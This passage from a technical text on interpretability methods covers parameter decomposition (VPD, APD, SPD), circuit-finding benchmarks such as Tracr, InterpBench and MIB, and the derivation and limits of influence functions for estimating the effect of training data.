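The search for damaging ablations can also be too strict. The 100 small effects in the example might be harmless interference between circuits in superposition, in which case a sensible description would leave them out. To limit this problem, Bushnaq and colleagues test the finished decomposition with one set of *r_c* values for all the texts in a batch, so the search can't tailor the values to the noise of a single text. They have no firm rule for how much robustness is enough.

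### VPD on a small language model

Bushnaq and colleagues trained a four-layer transformer with 67 million parameters, then decomposed all 24 of its attention and MLP matrices, but not its embeddings. VPD started with 38,912 subcomponents and ended with 9,972 whose average causal importance was above one in a million. A token used 205 of these on average, or 2.1%.

The table shows how well the model predicts text when only some subcomponents stay on. The last column gives the share of its training compute that the original model had used when it reached the same loss.

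| Subcomponents kept | Loss | Training compute recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All | 2.72 | 82.4% |
| Important ones, with the rest at random strengths | 2.84 | 26.9% |
| Only those with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 11.8% |
| Only those with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8.0% |

On their own, the subcomponents marked as important predict text about as well as the original model did an eighth of the way through training. This is a real loss of ability, but the only comparable figure Bushnaq and colleagues know of is 10%, for a sparse autoencoder with 16 million features that replaced a single layer of GPT-4. They warn that the comparison assumes both models used their training compute with similar efficiency.

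A direct comparison of VPD with two kinds of transcoder replaced all four MLP layers at once. Per-layer transcoders write to one layer each, and cross-layer transcoders write to several. VPD raised the loss less at the same level of sparsity, whether sparsity was measured by active units per matrix, active units per MLP or active parameters. However, VPD had been trained to match the model's final output, while the transcoders had been trained to match each layer's activations. When both methods were trained and tested on the same range of objectives, VPD's advantage disappeared, though it still degraded less when the test objective differed from the training objective. The first result therefore reflects the choice of objective as much as the choice between weights and activations.

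The evidence on feature splitting is stronger. Bushnaq and colleagues repeated the decomposition with half, twice and four times as many subcomponents. Each run ended with 6,500 to 7,000 by a stricter count of only those active at least once per million tokens, with about the same sparsity and accuracy. The transcoders, by contrast, used nearly all of their features at both sizes tested, 4,000 and 32,000. VPD's stable count shows that the number of units it finds isn't just a result of how many the user supplied, though it doesn't prove that they are the right units.

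To test whether the inputs that activate each unit have something in common, Bushnaq and colleagues also had a language model pick out an unrelated example from a set. VPD scored about as well as transcoders trained layer by layer, but only after they ignored importances below 0.1.

### Attention spread over several heads

Transcoders replace MLP layers and leave attention as it is. VPD decomposes the attention matrices too, and because it treats each matrix as a whole, a subcomponent can span all six heads of a layer. For a head *h*, the score that decides how much token *t* attends to an earlier token *s* is a sum over pairs of a query subcomponent *c* and a key subcomponent *c′*:

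Σ (*v_c* · *x_t*) · (*u_cʰ* · *R u_c′ʰ*) · (*v_c′* · *x_s*).

Here *x_t* and *x_s* are the normalised residual streams at the two tokens, and the rotation *R* depends on the distance between them. The first and last factors measure how strongly each token activates its subcomponent. The middle factor comes from the weights alone and measures how strongly the two subcomponents interact in each head at each distance.

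In the second layer, one head puts about 60% of its attention on the previous token, so a researcher working with heads would call it the previous-token head. Most of the other heads in that layer show the same tendency more weakly. VPD traces much of this tendency to one pair, query subcomponent 316 and key subcomponent 329, which are important on 96.7% and 99.8% of tokens, respectively. Their interaction is strongest at short distances in several heads. Ablating query 316 sharply reduced attention to recent tokens in every head that had attended strongly to them, while ablating other query subcomponents made no visible difference. The heads seem to read mostly different information from the recent tokens, though Bushnaq and colleagues consider this evidence weak.

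The same query also pairs with key subcomponent 119, which responds to punctuation, brackets and line breaks. This pair directs attention to earlier boundaries in the text, at distances that differ between heads. A single head can therefore contribute to several behaviours that are each spread across several heads. Ablating one head would remove part of both behaviours, so the head's leave-one-out effect could not separate them.

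Some functions are less widely spread. Query subcomponent 308 works mainly through one head, with a smaller contribution from another. It activates on verbs such as "is" and "seems", but it is usually important only after words such as "it" or "there". It is rather crude, because it often attends back to an unrelated "it" in an earlier sentence.

### How the model predicts "her"

After "The princess lost", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. To find the subcomponents responsible, Bushnaq and colleagues learned a new set of importances for this prediction alone, again testing them with random and adversarial ablations. They then drew an attribution graph, scoring the edge from subcomponent *c′* to subcomponent *c* as

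(gradient of *c* with respect to *c′*) × (activation of *c′*) × (importance of *c′*).

Gradients were blocked through all other subcomponents, so each score measures only a direct effect. The graph has 150 subcomponents, and its two strongest routes to the answer are easy to follow.

One route carries gender information. In the first layer, two MLP subcomponents respond to "princess". The second is active on female names and words about women, but also in some unrelated contexts. In the fourth layer, attention moves this information from "princess" to "lost", as part of a general tendency to attend to the previous token. An output subcomponent there raises the logit of "her", and ablating it makes "his" the most likely word.

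The other route starts at "lost". MLP subcomponents in the first layer respond to verbs and activate others in the third layer, which raise the probability of an object pronoun.

When Bushnaq and colleagues learned the importances without random or adversarial ablations, only six subcomponents remained, almost all from these two routes. The table shows the probability of "her" with each set.

| Treatment of all other subcomponents | 6 kept | 150 kept |
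|---|---|---|
| Held at their learned importances | 0.895 | 1.000 |
| Random strengths | 0.969 | 0.999 |
| Adversarial strengths | below 0.0005 | 0.443 |

The six-part circuit does very well on the usual test, and even predicts "her" more confidently than the full model does. It fails the adversarial test because it doesn't suppress other computations that favour different words. Bushnaq and colleagues suspect that many published circuits have the same weakness, since the researchers who found them didn't run this kind of test. The 26-head circuit for indirect objects is consistent with this, because Wang and colleagues found sets of heads whose removal made the circuit and the full model disagree. However, an optimiser that can adjust thousands of strengths at once may create combinations that never occur in a normal run. The adversarial result shows that other subcomponents could change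 the answer, but not how much each normally contributes to it.

The prompt "The prince lost" gave a similar graph with 160 subcomponents. Of the 150 subcomponents in the princess graph, 95 were also in this one at the same token, including those on the verb route but not those that carry femaleness. When the model ran the princess prompt with only the six-part circuit for the prince, it predicted "his". The model may therefore treat the male pronoun as a default, overridden by evidence of a female subject.

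### Cost and remaining limits

VPD becomes much less resistant to adversarial ablation as the search for harmful ablations gets longer. The average divergence between the original and ablated predictions was 0.83 with 20 steps of search, 3.84 with 80 and 40.2 with 320. Some ablations therefore ruin the output even though they affect only supposedly unimportant subcomponents. This makes it risky to combine explanations of single prompts into an account of the whole model.

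An attribution graph also can't replace the network it describes, because its edges only summarise how strongly one subcomponent influences another on one prompt, which isn't enough to compute the output. Bushnaq and colleagues have begun to study how subcomponents interact inside the MLPs' nonlinear functions, but they don't yet have a full account. They also lack a general measure of simplicity, so they use rank and frequency as stand-ins. Other stand-ins might produce different components.

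The method can separate two mechanisms only if the model needs one without the other on some inputs. In the matrix example, if every input activated both pieces, many other splits would work just as well. A comment on the LessWrong post about *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* concedes that VPD would have trouble separating many circuits in one layer if the model used all of them on every token.

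Scale is the most immediate obstacle. The decomposed model has only 67 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards, but decomposing it still took a lot of computation. The network that predicts causal importances has about 540 million parameters, going by its published dimensions, or eight times as many as the model itself. Training the decomposition took 400,000 steps and about 13 billion tokens, roughly a quarter of the amount used to train the original model, and each step required running the model several times to find damaging ablations. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest decomposing a model only for a chosen subset of data, such as text on one subject. This might take much less computation, but it would miss subcomponents that matter only on other data.

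## Testing component methods on known mechanisms

A method can predict the effects of ablations well and still get the mechanism wrong. An ablation score shows how much a component matters, but components with the same score can have different functions. In the indirect-object circuit, for example, ablating an S-inhibition head would lower the logit difference whether the head passed on the repeated name or its position.

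Nobody knows the true circuit in a natural network, so researchers have often compared circuit-finding methods by checking their results against circuits that people found by hand. *InterpBench* (Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2024) points out that these hand-found circuits aren't completely faithful to the model, so when a method's result differs from one, either could be wrong. Some researchers therefore build networks whose mechanism they know in advance, even though such networks are less realistic.

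### Toy models

The simplest of these is a toy model of superposition, which squeezes its input through a narrow bottleneck and tries to restore it:

*x̂* = ReLU(*W*ᵀ*Wx* + *b*).

Braun and colleagues tested APD on one network with 5 input features and a bottleneck of 2 numbers, and on another with 40 features and a bottleneck of 10. Each column of *W* holds the direction for one feature and is needed only when that feature is present, so the columns are the true mechanisms. Singular value decomposition would return at most 2 pieces for the smaller network, so it could not find all 5 mechanisms.

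Two scores, both ideally 1, compare the learned components with the true columns. For each true column, the researchers find the component whose corresponding column is closest in direction. The direction score is the average cosine similarity between these paired columns, and the length score is the average ratio of their lengths.

| Network | APD direction | APD length | SPD direction | SPD length |
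|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 features, 2 dimensions | 0.998 | 0.893 | 1.000 | 0.993 |
| 40 features, 10 dimensions | 0.996 | 0.935 | 1.000 | 1.010 |
| 5 features, with identity matrix | failed | failed | 1.000 | 0.992 |
| 40 features, with identity matrix | failed | failed | 1.000 | 1.031 |

APD found the right directions, but its components were too short. It was also brittle on the smaller network, where it worked only after a change to how it computed attributions.

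These scores don't prove that a method separated the mechanisms, because a single component equal to the whole of *W* would match every column and score 1 on both. The evidence for separation comes from plots that show one feature's direction in each component. SPD's scores are a little more informative than APD's, because a rank-one subcomponent can write in only one direction and so can't match several different columns alone.

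The last two rows of the table show results from a harder test by Bushnaq and colleagues. They inserted an identity matrix, which passes numbers through unchanged, into the bottleneck. The network uses all of this matrix on almost every input, so a good method shouldn't divide it by feature. SPD can produce only rank-one pieces, so the right answer for the smaller network was 5 pieces for *W* and 2 for the identity matrix. SPD found exactly these, and its surplus subcomponents shrank to almost nothing. A transcoder with enough features could have kept splitting the identity matrix into finer pieces.

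The next toy network computes *y* = *x* + ReLU(*x*) for each of 100 inputs but has only 50 neurons, so it spreads each function over several neurons. To measure a neuron's part in a function, the researchers multiply the strength of its connection to the function's input by the strength of its connection to the output. They compare these products in the original network with those in the learned components.

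APD found a component for each of the 100 functions, although some components also held part of a second function. Braun and colleagues checked this by ablating half of the components. The error usually stayed low if they kept the components for the active inputs, and rose sharply if they didn't.

Bushnaq and colleagues had been unsure how this network's matrix that carries the neurons' outputs back to the residual stream should be decomposed. APD split it into about 100 pieces, roughly one for each function. SPD found 50 pieces that the network used together, which makes the whole matrix a single mechanism. The researchers now believe that APD's answer was wrong because of a poor choice of *k*, the number of components it could use. The right answer for this matrix therefore came partly from one of the methods being tested.

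SPD needs carefully chosen settings too. When the penalty on importance was too weak, several subcomponents served the same function. When it was too strong, SPD also split the output weights roughly by function, as APD had done. The reconstruction error rose in that case, which would be a warning even if the true mechanisms were unknown.

To test mechanisms that span layers, Braun and colleagues divided the 50 neurons between two MLP layers. APD still found the functions, but more of its components mixed two functions together. APD struggled with networks of more than two layers. SPD handled a three-layer network with 51 neurons and 102 functions. But each SPD subcomponent lies in a single layer, and Bushnaq and colleagues used the known answer to group the subcomponents, so the test doesn't show that SPD can find mechanisms across layers unaided.

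### Transformers compiled from programs

These toy networks have no attention. *Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) produces transformers with a known mechanism by compiling a program directly into weights, without training. The user writes the program in RASP, a small language whose operations correspond to parts of a transformer.

One example program computes, at each token, the fraction of tokens so far that are "x". For the input "x a c x", the results are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/2. The compiler works in six steps.

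1. Draw the program as a graph. Here the tokens determine a variable that records whether each token is "x", and this variable determines the share.
2. List the values that each variable could take.
3. Translate each operation separately, using a library of hand-designed blocks. An operation on single tokens becomes an MLP, here one that outputs 1 for "x" and 0 for anything else. An operation that combines tokens becomes an attention head, here one that averages those values over all tokens so far.
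4. Assign the blocks to layers so that each comes after the blocks it depends on.
5. Give every variable its own directions in the residual stream, at right angles to those of all other variables.
6. Write out the result as ordinary weight matrices.

The compiled model's residual stream has 14 dimensions. Twelve hold the input, one records whether the token is "x", and one holds the share. Attention and MLP layers must alternate, starting with attention, so the model also has two layers that do nothing, an attention layer at the start and an MLP layer at the end.

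Tracr models are very different from trained networks. Most of their weights and activations are zero, and no two variables share a direction. They also have no normalisation, so ablating one part can't rescale the contributions of the others. A method could do well on these models and still fail on a network with superposition. Lindner and colleagues tried to make the models more realistic by training a projection that compresses the residual stream into fewer dimensions, but Gupta and colleagues note that parts of the model that were entirely zero stay that way.

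Lindner and colleagues left testing interpretability methods to later work. Conmy and colleagues then used Tracr models in a small comparison of ACDC with subnetwork probing, which uses gradient descent to learn which parts of a network are unnecessary. The two methods got similar scores.

### Trained networks with a known circuit

Gupta and colleagues combine a known circuit with ordinary training. They take a Tracr model and assign each of its heads and MLPs to a head or MLP in the same layer of a new transformer. The new transformer has extra heads that don't belong to the circuit. Training then uses three losses:

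- The network must give the right output in an ordinary run.
- The experimenter copies an assigned part's activation from a run on one input, the source, into a run on another, the base. The output must match that of the Tracr model after the same swap.
- The experimenter makes the same kind of swap in an unassigned part. The output must not change.

The first two losses come from an older method, interchange intervention training. They aren't enough because they can miss effects from parts outside the intended circuit, which the third loss penalises. Suppose the network should compute 3*x* + 2 by adding the outputs of three parts. The assigned part outputs 3*x* + 2, and the two unassigned parts output *x* and −*x*. With a base of 1 and a source of 4, the ordinary output is 5, and swapping the assigned part gives 14, as it should, so the older method would accept this network. But swapping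 the unassigned part that outputs *x* gives 8 instead of 5.

For the 16 main models, Gupta and colleagues continued training until both kinds of swap gave the right result on every validation example. An unassigned part can still contribute a constant, because swapping one constant for an identical one changes nothing. Replacing unassigned parts with their means had no effect on the output, but replacing them with zero did. Gupta and colleagues concede that their circuits may not be entirely true, but note that many researchers consider zero ablation unreliable.

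They score methods by AUROC, the chance that a random edge from the true circuit ranks above a random edge from outside it. A random ranking gets 0.5 on average, and a perfect one gets 1. ACDC did significantly better than subnetwork probing (*p* ≈ 0.0004), a difference that the earlier comparison hadn't shown. A random ACDC result would be higher than a random subnetwork probing result about 74% of the time. ACDC also beat plain EAP, but not EAP with integrated gradients.

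The test networks may have put plain EAP at a disadvantage. Gupta and colleagues found that these networks have very small gradients, possibly because training continued until the swaps worked perfectly. Language models may not have this problem. Gupta and colleagues also conclude that EAP with integrated gradients is as good as ACDC because the test found no significant difference, but a test on 16 models could easily miss a real one. Each model is also very small and performs only one task. The authors regard the benchmark as a minimum requirement, since a method that fails here is unlikely to succeed on a large language model.

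### The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

*MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, uses natural language models. Its circuit track covers GPT-2 small, Qwen-2.5 (0.5 billion parameters), Gemma-2 (2 billion) and Llama-3.1 (8 billion). The tasks are indirect object identification, two-digit arithmetic, multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects, and school science questions. The benchmark pairs each prompt with a fixed counterfactual prompt, which usually has a different right answer.

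Without an answer key, the benchmark measures how well a circuit preserves the model's behaviour. Let *m* be the logit of the right answer minus the logit of the counterfactual prompt's answer. The faithfulness of a circuit *C* is

*f*(*C*) = (*m*(*C*) − *m*(∅)) / (*m*(*N*) − *m*(∅)),

where *N* is the full model and ∅ is the model with everything ablated. A value of 1 means that the circuit prefers the right answer exactly as strongly as the model does.

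To avoid choosing one circuit size, the benchmark measures faithfulness at ten sizes, from 0.1% of the edges to all of them, and summarises the curve of faithfulness against size in two ways. The circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under the curve, and higher is better. The circuit-model distance (CMD) is the area between the curve and 1, and 0 is best. If faithfulness were 0.8 over half of the range and 1.2 over the other half, the CPR would be 1.0, but the CMD would be 0.2. Finding the parts that help the model answer correctly raises the CPR, but a good CMD also requires finding the parts that make it less likely to do so, such as the negative name movers in the indirect-object circuit.

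The table shows results for the indirect-object task. Its first column comes from a separate small network, which the benchmark's creators trained to contain a known circuit for this task. The brackets show the replacement value each method used to find its circuits. EAP-IG appears both in its usual version, which blends the two prompts, and in a version that blends the activations.

| Method | AUROC, known circuit | CMD, GPT-2 | CMD, Qwen | CPR, GPT-2 | CPR, Qwen |
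|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.72 | – | – |
| Exact edge patching | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.49 | 2.30 | 1.21 |
| EAP (counterfactual) | 0.73 | 0.03 | 0.15 | 1.20 | 0.26 |
| EAP (mean) | 0.78 | 0.29 | 0.18 | 0.29 | 0.71 |
| EAP (optimal constant) | 0.77 | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.95 | 0.70 |
| EAP-IG, blended prompts | 0.71 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 1.85 | 1.63 |
| EAP-IG, blended activations | 0.81 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 1.82 | 1.63 |
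| Node attribution patching | 0.30 | 0.38 | 0.33 | 0.28 | 0.30 |

On average across tasks, EAP-IG with blended prompts did best on both CMD and CPR. Exact patching did surprisingly badly on models other than GPT-2, given that EAP is only an approximation of it. *MIB* suggests that exact patching may have done worse because it was run on fewer examples, since it takes so long. The effects of single edges may also fail to predict the effect of removing many at once.

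The AUROC of 0.28 is harder to explain, because noise from a small sample should push the score towards 0.5, not below it. But the random scores got 0.44, so chance may have a large effect on results from one small network. If the result isn't due to chance, the method with the best CMD on GPT-2 tends to rank edges in the known circuit below edges outside it.

Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, report later results from three teams. One team averaged the scores of three EAP variants and a method that learns which edges to prune. This raised the CPR on the indirect-object task to 2.43 for GPT-2 and 1.88 for Qwen. Another team recomputed EAP-IG scores on resampled data, discarded edges whose scores kept changing sign, and chose the rest by a more careful optimisation. Its CMD was 0.02 for GPT-2 and 0.01 for Qwen, but on multiple-choice questions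 with Llama it was 0.45, compared with 0.09 for plain EAP. A third method, which scores whole paths from input to output, got a CMD of 0.02 on GPT-2 and 0.57 on Qwen. Results are missing for many combinations of model and task, and Arad and colleagues see no clear winner.

### How the verdict depends on the test

The choice of ablation method can reverse a ranking, as Miller and colleagues warned in 2024, and so can the choice of metric. For EAP on Qwen, using counterfactual activations instead of means slightly improves the CMD, from 0.18 to 0.15, but worsens the CPR from 0.71 to 0.26. On GPT-2, the counterfactual version scores better on both metrics. On the known circuit, the version with means has the higher AUROC.

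The final tests also favour methods that use counterfactual activations to find the circuit, because the tests ablate everything outside the circuit with those same activations. The choice of counterfactual prompt matters too, as it does in patching. If the prompt contains a random name, the test only measures whether the model prefers the right name to a random one.

The result can also depend on whether a method selects edges or whole components. The benchmark treats a circuit that includes a component as including all of that component's outgoing edges, so circuits made of whole components look large. On multiple-choice questions with Llama, EAP-IG does better than its component-level counterpart on CMD, where lower is better (0.14 compared with 0.33), but worse on CPR, where higher is better (1.05 compared with 1.87).

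A CPR well above 1 means that the circuits prefer the right answer much more strongly than the model does. For Gemma on the indirect-object task, EAP-IG has a CPR of 3.20 and a CMD of 0.04. No single series of circuits could have both values, because an average faithfulness of 3.2 would put the CMD at 2.2 or more. The two values must therefore come from different circuits, chosen using the same edge scores. A claim that a method is faithful needs to specify the metric, the replacement value and the kind of part.

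### Consistency and specificity

Li and Subramani ask whether a circuit stays the same across prompts for one task, and whether it differs from the circuits for other tasks. They applied EAP-IG and RelP to five models, using 1,000 examples of each of six tasks. They took the top 10% of components for each example as that example's circuit, and defined the task's circuit as the components that appear in at least half of the example circuits. They repeated the procedure with single MLP neurons as the components.

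Consistency measures how much of each example's circuit the task's circuit covers. Specificity is the accuracy a task loses from ablating its own circuit, minus the average accuracy it loses from ablating another task's circuit.

| Parts and method | Consistency (median) | Specificity (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLP layers, EAP-IG | 88.6% | 0.7 |
| Heads and MLP layers, RelP | 78.4% | 5.4 |
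| Neurons, EAP-IG | 3.9% | 29.4 |
| Neurons, RelP | 4.5% | 26.8 |

Circuits of attention heads and MLP layers are stable across examples, but ablating one hurts unrelated tasks almost as much as its own. Most of the circuits passed a test of necessity, in which ablating them did more damage than ablating a random set of the same size and type. That test doesn't distinguish components that carry out the task from components that every task needs. Ablating a neuron circuit does far more damage to its own task than to unrelated ones, but few of the same neurons recur from one example to the next. In a preliminary check on Gemma-2-2B, circuits made of sparse autoencoder features behaved much like neuron circuits.

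The overlap comes mainly from MLP layers. In Llama-3.2-3B, 17 components belonged to the EAP-IG circuits of all six tasks, and 14 of them were MLP layers. One of the three shared heads mostly attends to the start of the text. Merullo and colleagues earlier found that the indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 Medium shares 78% of its attention heads with the circuit for a task about coloured objects, and took this as a sign of a shared algorithm. Li and Subramani argue that overlap alone can't support that conclusion, because even addition and science questions have overlapping circuits. But their evidence bears less directly on attention heads, since only three of the shared components were heads.

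A circuit can also be correct without being specific to one task. Two tasks may both need an early MLP layer to interpret the words, and a complete account of either task would then include that layer. Low specificity is a more serious problem for someone who wants to remove one ability and leave the rest intact.

### Several circuits for one behaviour

Méloux and colleagues reported in 2025 that several incompatible circuits can pass the same tests. In the earlier example of two redundant parts, A and B, a circuit with only A reproduces the model's output, and so does a circuit with only B. Neither circuit could be any smaller, and they have no parts in common.

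One response is to also require that ablating the circuit destroys the behaviour. Neither A nor B passes this test alone, but A and B together do. The combined circuit is no longer the smallest one that reproduces the output, so the test conflicts with the aim of finding the smallest circuit. Another response is to accept more than one circuit and choose between them by purpose. Either A or B is enough to reproduce the behaviour, but removing the behaviour requires finding both.

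More flexible explanations make the problem worse. The second track of *MIB* tests methods for finding where a model stores a particular variable, such as the continent a city is on. A method learns a function that converts an activation into a new set of numbers. The experimenter then copies the numbers for the variable from one run into another and checks whether the answer changes as expected. For the continent variable in Llama-3.1, Arad and colleagues report that the standard method, which only looks for directions in the activation, succeeded 75% of the time on average. Two versions with nonlinear functions reached 83% and 84%.

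The higher scores may not mean better explanations. Arad and colleagues cite Sutter and colleagues, who show that a sufficiently flexible function can locate almost any variable, including one that the model doesn't use. Arad and colleagues call for further checks that the variable belongs to the model and not to the learned function. Researchers could run one such check on a network with a known mechanism, by testing whether the method also finds a variable that the network never computes.

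## Estimating a training example's effect from the trained model

Influence functions estimate a training example's effect from the slope and curvature of the loss at the trained parameters. They therefore need only the finished model, rather than the hundreds of thousands of training runs that datamodels need.

### Deriving the influence function

Influence functions come from robust statistics, where Hampel introduced them in 1974. Cook and Weisberg later worked out how a fitted model responds when one data point gains or loses weight. Koh and Liang applied the method to neural networks in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (2017).

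Write *L*(*z*, *θ*) for the loss on example *z* with parameters *θ*, and *θ̂* for the trained parameters.

1. Training minimises the average loss *J*(*θ*) over *n* examples. Reduce the weight of *z* by *ε*, which changes the objective to *J*(*θ*) − *εL*(*z*, *θ*), and write *θ*(*ε*) for the new minimum. With *ε* = 0 this is *θ̂*. With *ε* = 1/*n* the example is gone.
2. The gradient is zero at a minimum, so ∇*J*(*θ*(*ε*)) − *ε*∇*L*(*z*, *θ*(*ε*)) = 0.
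3. Differentiate this equation with respect to *ε* and set *ε* to 0. The result is *H* · d*θ*/d*ε* = ∇*L*(*z*), where *H* is the Hessian of the average loss.
4. Solve for d*θ*/d*ε* and multiply by 1/*n*. Removing *z* moves the parameters by about (1/*n*) *H*⁻¹∇*L*(*z*).
5. Take the dot product with the gradient of the loss on the query, the example whose prediction needs explaining:

change in query loss ≈ (1/*n*) ∇*L*(query)ᵀ *H*⁻¹ ∇*L*(*z*).

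A positive result means removing *z* would raise the query loss, so *z* helped. An attribution score for the loss has the opposite sign because it measures the effect of keeping *z*.

The mean of three numbers provides a small test of the formula. The mean of 1, 2 and 6 is 3, and removing the 6 lowers it to 1.5, a shift of −1.5. The mean is the value of *θ* that minimises the average of ½(*x* − *θ*)². At *θ* = 3, the gradient for the 6 is 3 − 6 = −3 and the second derivative is 1, so the formula predicts a shift of −3/3 = −1. The true shift is always *n*/(*n* − 1) times the predicted one, because *H* still includes the removed number's curvature. This factor is 1.5 for three numbers and 1.00002 for 50,000.

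The last step adds its own error. For a query of 5, removing the 6 raises the loss from 2 to 6.125, an increase of 4.125. The query's gradient is 3 − 5 = −2, so the formula gives an increase of only 2. Part of the gap comes from the underestimated shift, and the rest comes from treating the query's loss as linear.

*H*⁻¹ accounts for the other training examples. In directions where the loss curves steeply, moving the parameters would raise the loss on many other examples, so removing one example shifts the parameters very little. In flat directions, the same move raises the loss less, so the parameters shift further. *Steering by Influence* (2026) describes the result as favouring influence specific to a concept over directions that disturb the whole model.

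Koh and Liang showed how much *H*⁻¹ matters with a logistic regression that distinguishes handwritten 1s from 7s. Pixel values are never negative, so without *H*⁻¹ every training image of a 7 seems to help on a test image of a 7, and every 1 seems to hurt. With *H*⁻¹, many of the harmful images were themselves 7s. They looked so different from the test image that they made the model less likely to classify it as a 7.

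### Which assumptions deep networks break

The derivation assumes that training reached a unique minimum, that the loss curves upwards in every direction around it, and that removing the example is a small change. Logistic regression with a penalty on large weights meets these conditions. On a ten-digit version of the handwriting task, Koh and Liang removed each of the 500 most influential training images in turn, retrained, and found that the actual changes in loss closely matched the predictions.

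Deep networks violate the first three assumptions. Developers usually stop training before the loss reaches a minimum. A network with more parameters than training examples has many equally good minima, and which one training reaches depends on the initial parameters. Its Hessian can have zero or negative eigenvalues, so *H*⁻¹ may not exist, or may move the parameters towards a higher loss. The fourth assumption holds for one example among thousands but not for a large group.

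Practitioners deal with the Hessian in two ways. One is damping, which adds a small number *λ* to every eigenvalue. The other is to replace *H* with the Gauss-Newton matrix,

*G* = (1/*n*) Σ *Jᵢ*ᵀ*CᵢJᵢ*.

*Jᵢ* holds the derivatives of the network's outputs on example *i* with respect to the parameters, and *Cᵢ* holds the second derivatives of the loss with respect to those outputs. *G* therefore keeps the curvature of the loss function but drops the curvature of the network. For common losses, *G* has no negative eigenvalues, so *G* + *λI* has an inverse.

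With these repairs, the formula gives an estimate for any network, but the estimate may not match the effect of retraining. In 2020, Basu and colleagues found that influence estimates for neural networks often failed to predict this effect, and called them "fragile". Koh and Liang had reported useful results for a small convolutional network, but they retrained it for 30,000 steps from *θ̂* instead of from random parameters.

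### The question that damped estimates answer

Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, split the mismatch into five parts.

| Source of the mismatch | Retraining without the example | Damped influence estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Starts from random parameters | Starts from the trained parameters |
| Proximity | Lets the parameters move any distance | Penalises distance, because of the damping |
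| Convergence | Trains to a minimum | Starts wherever training stopped |
| Linearisation | Removes the example fully | Extrapolates from a tiny change in weight |
| Solver | Needs no inverse | Computes the inverse only approximately |

They measured each part on tasks including classification, regression and language modelling. The first three parts accounted for most of the mismatch. The last two, the only real approximation errors, were at least ten times smaller for most networks.

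The estimates are therefore fairly accurate answers to a different question, which Bae and colleagues define through the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF). It gives the parameters that minimise

(1/*n*) Σ *Dᵢ*(*θ*, *θ̂*) − *εL*(*z*, *θ*) + (*λ*/2)‖*θ* − *θ̂*‖²,

with *ε* = 1/*n* for a full removal. *Dᵢ* is the Bregman divergence, which measures how far the model's output on example *i* has moved from the trained model's output. For a loss ℓ with outputs *y* now and *ŷ* before,

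*D* = ℓ(*y*) − ℓ(*ŷ*) − ∇ℓ(*ŷ*) · (*y* − *ŷ*).

The Bregman divergence is the squared distance between the two outputs for squared error, up to a constant, and the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the old and new predictions for the cross-entropy loss of language models. The PBRF describes how the model would change if it got worse at *z* while keeping its other predictions and its parameters close to what they are now.

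*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out that the divergence and the distance penalty are never negative and are both zero at *θ̂*. The trained model therefore exactly minimizes the new objective when *ε* = 0, even if it did not minimize the training loss. The divergence also has zero slope there, which removes the network's own curvature from the second derivative and leaves exactly *G* + *λI*. So the Gauss-Newton matrix, which was a rough substitute for the Hessian in the original derivation, is the correct Hessian for this question.

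The difference can be large even in the simplest model. If the data are 1,000 copies each of 1, 2 and 6, and training stopped at *θ* = 2, short of the mean of 3, then retraining to convergence without one of the 6s moves *θ* to 2.999, almost entirely because of the extra training. The influence formula gives a change of (2 − 6)/3,000 = −0.00133, and the PBRF without damping gives almost exactly the same.

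Bae and colleagues argue that the influence estimate is more useful than retraining in such cases, because extra training obscures the effect of a single example. This argument is reasonable for the convergence gap but less persuasive for the starting point, because someone who deletes data for legal reasons and trains a new model will start from random parameters. The PBRF is better suited to finding mislabelled or unusually influential examples than to predicting the result of a new training run.

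### Removing groups

The influence of a group is the sum of its members' scores, because the formula is linear in the examples' weights. If the fitted quantity is the mean of *n* numbers, removing *k* of them shifts it by *n*/(*n* − *k*) times the predicted amount. The true shift is therefore twice the prediction when half the data is removed, but the predictions still rank groups of the same size correctly.

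Redundant examples cause worse errors. Suppose ten identical training examples, each with the loss ½(1 − *θ*)², are the only ones that affect a parameter *θ*, while a penalty of ½*θ*² on the total loss pulls it towards zero. Training gives *θ* = 10/11, or 0.909. Removing one copy lowers it to 0.9, a drop of 0.0091, which is close to the formula's estimate of 0.0083. Removing all ten lowers it to 0, but the ten estimates add up to a drop of only 0.083, and even the exact leave-one-out effects add up to only 0.091. Recomputing the curvature without the group gives the right answer here, but it requires a new inverse for every group.

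Poor estimates of individual effects can matter more than the assumption that those effects add up. Ilyas and Engstrom removed random 1% subsets of the examples used to fine-tune Gemma-2B, a language model, to follow instructions. Existing attribution methods predicted the resulting losses no better than guessing, while their own method, which differentiates through the whole training run, reached a rank correlation of 0.97. Their method also adds up individual effects, so the older methods must have failed on these subsets because they estimated those effects poorly, not because they ignored interactions between examples. The older methods' estimates of effect size were also unreliable in the image experiments, where Ilyas and Engstrom had to rescale the predictions before plotting them against the true losses.

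### Avoiding the full inverse

GPT-2 small has about 124 million parameters, so its Hessian has 1.5 × 10¹⁶ entries and would take up about 60,000 terabytes. Koh and Liang avoid storing the full Hessian by multiplying the Hessian of one example's loss by a vector, which takes about as long as computing a gradient. Repeated multiplications approximate *s* = *H*⁻¹∇*L*(query), and each training example's score is then a single dot product with *s*. On the ten-digit task, 10 repeats of 5,000 such products gave accurate results. One repeat was noisier but still identified the most influential images.

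This still needs a long calculation for every query, plus the gradient of every training example. Methods for language models usually replace *H* with something easier to invert.

The simplest option is to ignore curvature and set *H* to the identity matrix. The score is then the dot product of the two gradients,

∇*L*(query) · ∇*L*(*z*),

often divided by their lengths so that examples with huge gradients don't fill the top of every ranking. This gradient similarity requires one gradient per example and no other preparation. (TracIn, an older method, adds up such products over several points in training.)

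### K-FAC and EK-FAC

Martens and Grosse developed K-FAC in 2015 to speed up training. It treats each weight matrix separately and ignores curvature between matrices. Even so, the curvature block for a matrix with 768 inputs and 3,072 outputs, like those in GPT-2 small's MLP layers, has 5.6 trillion entries.

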